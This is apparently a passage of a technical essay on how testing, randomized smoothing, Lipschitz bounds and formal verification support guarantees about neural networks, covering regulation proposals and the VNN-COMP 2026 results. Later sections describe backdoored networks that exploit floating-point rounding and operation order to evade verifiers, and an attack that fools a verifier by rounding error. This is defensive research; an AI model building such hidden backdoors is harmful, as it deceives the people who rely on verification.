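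Faster computers have also made much longer tests possible. If a simulator covers an hour of flight in one second, 10,000 copies of it cover three billion hours in three and a half days. In a retrospective on their paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation makes such tests feasible, and they deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit. But they add that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is correct, including the part that judges each result. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator leaves out the conditions that trigger a fault, no number of simulated hours alone can support more than 99.9 per cent confidence.

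### Randomised smoothing

All these limits arise because a test shows nothing about untested inputs. But sampling can support a claim about every input in a region if a theorem links the untested inputs to the tested ones.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a theorem for classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into classes. Any classifier f can be turned into a "smoothed" classifier g. Given an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose after random noise is added to every pixel of x. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To estimate g's answer, one runs f on many noisy copies of x and takes the most common result.

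Suppose f puts noisy copies of x in class A with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g puts every image within distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of x in class A. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 this is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16. No change to the image smaller than that can alter g's answer, even if an attacker chose it.

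The theorem assumes nothing about f. It works because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap heavily, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, so f's answers on one cloud restrict its answers on the other. Cohen and colleagues work out which f would be worst. It divides the space of images along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size r then lowers the probability of class A from p to

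$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of size 1 lowers it from 99 to 63 per cent, so class A still wins. It falls to 50 per cent at size 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius without knowing more about f.

The tester has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee again has a chance δ of being wrong. If 691 noisy copies are all classified as A, the zero-failure bound gives p ≥ 0.99 with δ = 0.001. Cohen and colleagues used the same δ and 100,000 copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise this limit only to about 4.3σ. The δ also applies to each image separately. If a tester certifies 500 images, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong may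 be as high as 39 per cent.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model g, so someone who certifies g and then uses the original model f has no guarantee. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) gives this as a reason not to use smoothing where the output must match the original model's, as in physics simulations. Users also have to estimate g's output by sampling. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' procedure returned no answer for 12 per cent of ImageNet images.

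Smoothing costs accuracy too. A large radius needs a lot of noise, and noise hides what is in the picture. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), useful certificates in practice require an f that can already cope with noise, usually because its developers trained it on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet by choosing the best σ for each radius:

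| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct, ignoring attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The percentages are shares of test images, so how well they predict results on other images depends on D, as with any sampled result. But a user can run the certification on each new image. The certificate then covers all small changes to that image, however unusual the image is, and the only remaining uncertainty is the probability δ that the certificate is wrong.

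This method can't help with the file server because adding one login to a sequence changes whether the server should grant the next read, whereas a little noise rarely changes what a photograph shows.

### Lipschitz bounds and grids

A different theorem removes δ as well. Suppose a function f gives each input a safety score, and an input is safe if its score is above zero. Suppose also that f has Lipschitz constant K, which means that two inputs at distance r have scores that differ by at most Kr. If f(x) > 0, then every input closer to x than f(x)/K is also safe.

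A tester can cover a whole domain with such regions. Suppose each of d input variables ranges from 0 to 1, and the tester divides the domain into small cubes of side s and tests the centre of each. No point is further than s√d/2 from a tested one. If every tested score is at least m, the whole domain is safe as long as Ks√d/2 < m. The number of tests is about

$$\left(\frac{K\sqrt d}{2m}\right)^{d}.$$

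With K = 1 and m = 0.1, a system with two input variables requires 64 tests, one with five requires about 249,000, and one with ten requires about 1.1 trillion. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables and would require more than 10^1,600 tests. The guarantee is exact and involves no ε, δ or test distribution, but it is practical only for systems with a few inputs.

The Lipschitz constant K needs a proven upper bound, because the steepest change between any two tested points shows only that K is at least that large. For a neural network, multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but it may be far above the true value. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give K = 1,024, which makes the certified distances tiny.

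*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building a network from parts that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. It scales the design to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, at a radius of 1, the share of images both classified correctly and certified was up to 8 per cent higher than for earlier networks of this kind. These certificates involve no random sampling, but each covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so covering every possible image would still need the grid.

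Most software has no useful K. For example, the server refuses a read after OORORO and grants one after OORORR, although the two sequences differ only in their last input.

### Proved bounds on a failure probability

Another approach keeps the test distribution but replaces sampling with proof. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume that a network's inputs follow a known normal distribution, and divide the input space into boxes. For each box, a sound verifier tries to prove that all inputs in the box are safe or that all are unsafe. A formula gives the probability that an input falls in each box. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and the total for the boxes proved unsafe is a lower bound on the probability of failure.

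The method draws random samples only to decide where to cut, so there is no δ.

Researchers tried this on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. For one network, they proved in 47 seconds that the probability of breaking a certain rule is at most 1.53 per cent. For another, the probability was between 2.8 and 7.7 per cent, so that network certainly breaks the rule for some inputs.

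Using a proof to remove δ gains little, because 904 clean tests alone would support the same bound of 1.53 per cent with δ at one in a million. The proofs also become weaker as inputs are added. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the verifier could not settle boxes containing between 8 and 65 per cent of the probability.

The difficulty is partly unavoidable. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that finding exactly which inputs produce a given output is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They therefore go back to sampling and apply the zero-failure bound inside each box.

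A proved ε has the same meaning as a sampled one, and it still assumes that real inputs follow D.

### Statistical certification as a basis for regulation

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators approve high-risk AI systems on the basis of sampled guarantees. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which it applies. The developer would then have to show by sampling that the system fails less often than that. (They call the threshold δ, but it corresponds to ε here.)

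Levy and Perl's main reason is a gap in the law: as they described it in April 2026, the EU's AI Act and the main American framework expect developers to control risk, but neither defines an acceptable level of risk or a way to measure it. Sampling works on models of any size without access to their internals, while exact verification needs that access and becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Levy and Perl also regard the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement, like a speed limit, that an authority should make in public rather than leave to the developer. An independent laboratory could repeat the test and prove a certificate wrong, which is hard to do with developers' current paperwork.

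The proposal deals with some of the problems above. Levy and Perl split the total risk by condition and weight each part by how common the condition is:

$$P_{\text{total}}\approx\sum_i \omega_i\,P(\text{failure}\mid\text{condition } i).$$

If glare takes up 5 per cent of driving time and a braking system fails once in 10,000 times in glare, glare adds five in a million to the total failure rate. If the same cars go to a sunnier country, the regulator can change the 5 per cent weight without repeating the tests. This works only for conditions that somebody has listed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a certificate lapses if conditions change materially, that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, and that the method does not cover deliberate attacks. The total does not account for severity, though an authority could set a separate threshold for each kind of failure.

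The threshold in their worked example, an automatic emergency brake, is harder to defend. They adopt 10^−9 failures per hour from aviation and say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't do the calculation. Even if we read the threshold as a rate per image, the inequality requires more than 2 × 10^18 images for an error margin below 10^−9 with 99 per cent confidence. Testing a million images a second would take over 70,000 years.

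The zero-failure bound is less demanding. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, one failure in a billion hours is about one in 4 × 10^13 pictures, and 1.7 × 10^14 pictures without a failure would be enough. A computer could process those in about five years at a million pictures a second, but they would have to be independent pictures of real driving conditions, and nobody has that many. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate.

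RoMA, the sampling tool they recommend, needs far fewer samples because it extrapolates. It makes random changes to an image and records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If these values appear to follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA calculates the probability of a failure from the distribution's tail. But a failure probability of 10^−9 corresponds to a value six standard deviations above the mean, and a thousand samples seldom reach beyond about three and a half. Suppose one change in 100,000 triggers a separate fault. A thousand samples would miss it 99 per cent of the time and may still look normally distributed, so RoMA could report a probability below 10^−9 when the true one is at least 10,000 times higher.

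Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which RoMA's estimates for small aircraft networks were within 1 per cent of the exact values. This is good evidence that RoMA is reliable for thresholds of a few per cent, but almost no evidence that it is reliable for a threshold of one in a billion.

Aviation is also a weaker precedent than they suggest, because its regulators set a failure probability without measuring software against it. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back in 2011, paraphrase the aviation software standard DO-178B as requiring a very low failure probability but certifying software by other, insufficient means, because nobody can demonstrate such a probability in practice.

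Levy and Perl expect developers to retrain a system that fails and test it again. Each new test gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck, so the regulator would have to lower δ every time, as Angluin's rule does.

Statistical certification looks much better when the threshold is modest and failures are simply counted. At 99 per cent confidence, 46,052 tests without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, without assuming a normal distribution. That is few enough tests for another laboratory to repeat. Whether one failure in 10,000 is acceptable for an emergency brake is not a technical question. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that when nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a strict requirement, society could openly accept a weaker one, at least early in the system's life, and treat this as a political decision about risk. The public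 stage of Levy and Perl's proposal would give regulators a way to make that decision.

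## What does an exact proof leave out?

An exact proof covers every input in its domain, but it applies to a mathematical description of the program, which can differ from the program that runs. Suppose somebody repairs the file server's code and proves that it refuses every read before a login. The proof assumes that the server always starts closed. If an operator restores the machine from a backup made while a user was logged in, the server comes back open, and the proof, though still valid, no longer describes what the server does.

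Neural networks are useful for measuring such gaps because researchers compare verifiers for them in a yearly competition and have built networks specifically to make those verifiers give wrong results.

### Can any input in this region produce a forbidden output?

A neural network f turns one list of numbers into another. The usual verification question names a region of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs B, and asks

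$$\text{is there an } x\in X \text{ with } f(x)\in B\,?$$

For an image classifier, X might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, and B might contain every output that puts the photograph in the wrong class. A proof that no image in X produces an output in B is an exact guarantee for the whole region.

Many networks consist mainly of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For such networks the question is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input x by running the network, but no known method quickly finds a valid x in every case where one exists.

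*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that shows where the difficulty comes from. The benchmark turns instances of 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem, into neural networks. Each instance has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find values that make every clause true.

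In the network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One way to encode the clause "a or b or not c" is the unit

$$\text{ReLU}(c-a-b),$$

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x. This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If B contains the outputs for which both kinds of total are zero, an input produces a forbidden output exactly when it solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast.

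### Bounds and cases

A verifier can't try every input, so it calculates limits on the output for the whole region at once. Take y = x − ReLU(2x − 1) again, with x between 0 and 1, and suppose outputs above 0.6 are forbidden. The crudest method bounds each term separately. Since x is at most 1 and the ReLU is at least 0, y is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 0.6, even though its actual maximum is 0.5.

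Linear bound propagation does better by keeping track of how each part depends on x. For any number α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. Therefore

$$y\;\le\; x-\alpha(2x-1).$$

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can still reach 1. With α = ½ it equals ½ for every x, which proves that y never exceeds 0.6. A large network has many such slopes, and the verifier adjusts them together to tighten the final bound.

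A verifier can also split the problem into cases. If 2x − 1 is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If 2x − 1 is positive, y = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole region, and if they are too loose, it splits the region or fixes the sign of some unit's input. It drops every case whose bounds rule out all forbidden outputs and splits the rest again. If no cases remain, the verifier has proved the property.

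Either method is enough in this example. In a large network, the slack in the bounds accumulates, and n units whose signs are undecided can produce up to 2^n cases. If the verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for these verifiers. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from the seven that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a network, a region, a set of forbidden outputs and a time limit. The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. These are the 2026 results for some of the tools:

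| Tool | Solved | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 (41%) | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 (17%) | 204 | 355 | 2 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it nearly won.

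Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer. Wrong answers include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate gave the most, 955, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

The share of questions a verifier solves depends heavily on which ones the organisers include. One set had 60 questions about image classifiers, 36 of them chosen because α,β-CROWN had timed out or needed more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. It solved all 18 questions about a network with 138 million parameters, so size alone doesn't make a question hard.

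### A correct answer is not always a proof

Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so a guess was worthwhile only if it had about a 94 per cent chance of being right. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample. A false "safe" verdict is therefore penalized only if some tool finds an input that refutes it.

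SobolBox runs the network on evenly spread inputs, searches around the most extreme results, and returns "safe" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. The search can miss a narrow peak, so its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The competition still counted 204 of them as correct and penalised the tool only twice.

One benchmark tests soundness directly with 60 questions, some of which have planted counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, all on questions for which another tool had found a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, received one, on a question that no tool has settled. Nobody had refuted a "safe" verdict on that question, so the penalty was probably for reporting a violation with a counterexample that failed the check. α,β-CROWN solved the other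 59 questions, but on this benchmark the penalty put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no mistakes.

The results for vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, are harder to interpret. A tool called ACT returned "safe" on all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks. But the benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. We can't tell from the score how many of its 77 extra verdicts have a valid proof.

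Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof with each "safe" answer. A separate program could then check the proof, as with the certificates for loops, so a bug in the verifier alone could no longer produce a false "safe" answer.

### When both answers count as correct

Suppose outputs of 1 or more are forbidden and a network's highest output is 0.99995. One tool can prove the network safe, while another returns a counterexample, the input that gives 0.99995. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, because computers round numbers, so they could accept both of these contradictory answers.

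In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing tolerance on inputs, so a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the input region. They run it through a fixed version of one software package. If the output is forbidden with no tolerance applied, the violation is established and any tool that answered "safe" loses points. If the output falls short of being forbidden by at most 10^−4, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the tools that answered "safe" lose none.

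Both tools in the example can therefore still score points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The package they use also rounds numbers, so the verdict near the boundary depends on which software runs the network.

### Arithmetic that rounds

Most of these verifiers reason about real numbers, but networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The computer rounds after each operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a small example with the function

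$$\text{SoftSign}(x)=\frac{x}{|x|+1}.$$

A proof that SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases would be correct for real numbers but not for a program that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. In such a program, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. The error comes from adding 1 in the denominator. The exact sum is 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds it to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator too large and the result too small.

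Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 equals 0, because that format can't store 16,777,217. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network file can describe several slightly different programs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to settle every question given enough time. They darkened a photograph until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted change would alter its class. Then they used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it. They added tiny random changes to the result, of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until rounding error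 made the network misclassify the image. They found such images for each of the five ways of running the network they tried, although MIPVerify had reported a proof that none existed.

These images lie extremely close to the boundary between two classes, and an ordinary user would rarely encounter one. A verifier could also require a safety margin larger than the rounding error, but someone would have to prove how large that error can get. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc patches and parameter tuning will not fix the problem. They recommend modelling the rounding or using networks that calculate with whole numbers.

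### Backdoors that depend on the computer

An attacker who supplies the network can make rounding errors large. The attacker can build in the sum above, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, and design the network to behave normally when the result is 1 and misbehave when it is 0. A verifier that uses real-number arithmetic always computes 1 and reports no problem. A computer that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point always gets 0, so the network misbehaves when it is run.

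*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tests verifiers on networks with backdoors of this kind, which depend on numerical precision or the order of operations. Under its strict standard, a verifier should find the backdoor even if it appears only under some orders, because listing all the orders that a complex computing environment might use is very hard.

Rounding is only one of the differences between the verified network and the one that runs. *TorchLean* (2026) also lists the programs that export the network to another format, the optimisers that rearrange it, and the libraries that execute it. An error in any of these can mean that the proof describes a different network from the one that runs. TorchLean therefore gives the network a single mathematical definition in the proof assistant Lean and uses it throughout. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*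 (2026) addresses rounding for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

### Verifying the code that runs

General software verifiers already reason about 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, so in principle they could verify a network's actual code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks. They had worked out most of the right answers in advance, and they gave each verifier 15 minutes per program.

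On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 per cent. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but reported 121 violations that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, though they made no changes to it for the study. The benchmark includes 331 questions converted from VNN-COMP about networks with at most a few hundred neurons. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other seven tools solved none.

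Tools that handle very large networks mostly ignore rounding, while those that model it fail on quite small networks. PyRAT is a partial exception. Its developers say it accounts for rounding on an ordinary processor, but not when it uses a graphics processor for speed.

Even bit-by-bit verification needs assumptions. The C language doesn't specify the exact results of functions such as sine, so they can differ between libraries. For programs that call such functions, adding one library's code removed almost all of the wrong verdicts from the verifiers CBMC and Pinaka, but the verdicts then apply only to computers that use that library.

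The verifier may also have bugs. When Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC on the benchmark, the 2022 and 2023 versions gave many wrong "safe" verdicts. The cause was a faulty implementation of a sound algorithm that has nothing to do with neural networks, and nobody had noticed the fault until an early version of the benchmark came out. The next year's version cut the number of wrong verdicts from 295 to zero.

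### When the surroundings are a model too

A network that steers an aircraft receives pictures from a camera, and no formula describes every picture the camera could take. One VNN-COMP benchmark therefore replaces the camera with a second network, which generates a picture of the taxiway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. Several tools answered all 60 questions about the combined networks. Their proofs cover every picture the generator can produce within the given input ranges, but not the pictures it never produces, which may include a wet runway at dusk.

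Another benchmark involves a controller for a small drone, with a network trained to approximate the equations of flight used in place of the equations themselves. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems in the benchmark. Those proofs show that the controller keeps the approximate drone stable. Proving the same for a real drone would require bounding the approximation error, which is not part of the competition.

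A third benchmark is meant for chatbots that must admit to being machines or avoid giving dangerous medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies them. The designers rephrased each sentence in many ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting points. A proof shows that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A rephrasing that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A counterexample, in turn, may be a point in the box that does not correspond to any sentence. On the benchmark's 1,080 questions, α,β-CROWN found 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

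### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative but need not be absolute, so a proof that the probability of harm is below one in a million would count.

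In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof is only about symbols. He argues that its value in the real world depends on the world model and the data fed into it. For the threats that people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, that model would have to include a great deal of biology that nobody can simulate. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds has made a similar criticism. In both accounts, the hard part is getting the world model and the specification right, rather than completing the proof.

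A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Let Δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the world model and the real world give to the same event. Then

$$\Pr_{\text{world}}[\text{harm}]\;\le\;\Pr_{\text{model}}[\text{harm}]+\Delta.$$

If the verifier proves that harm has a probability of one in a million in the model, but the model's error Δ may be as large as 1 per cent, the proof guarantees only that the probability of harm in the real world is at most just over 1 per cent. Reducing Δ requires evidence about the world rather than a better proof, and much of that evidence would come from sampling. The inequality also assumes that the definition of harm is correct, but that definition can be wrong, like any other learned or hand-written requirement.

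Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that advanced AI would make such proofs practical. If a separate checker verifies the proof, as in guess and check, people could let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof. They also suggested extracting what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify than the network. This answers the objection that proofs take too much work, but not Dickson's objection, because the checker accepts whatever world model it is given.

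A more direct answer is that the model may be inaccurate as long as it errs on the safe side. The certificate for the car approaching a wall remains valid if the engineer assumes weaker brakes than the car has. More generally, a certificate remains valid if the model allows for everything that can happen, even if it also allows for much that can't. This works for brakes because it is clear which error is safe. It is much less clear what a cautious model of a conversation or a cell would assume. Exaggerating every danger does not help, since no useful system would then pass verification.

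The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Vibecheck shows that AI can already do much of the work of building a good verifier, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. ARIA, the British public research agency where Dalrymple designed a programme along these lines, helped fund Manino and colleagues' study. But the world models in VNN-COMP 2026 describe a taxiing aircraft or a small drone with a handful of variables, and none of the competition's scores measure how well those models match real aircraft and drones.
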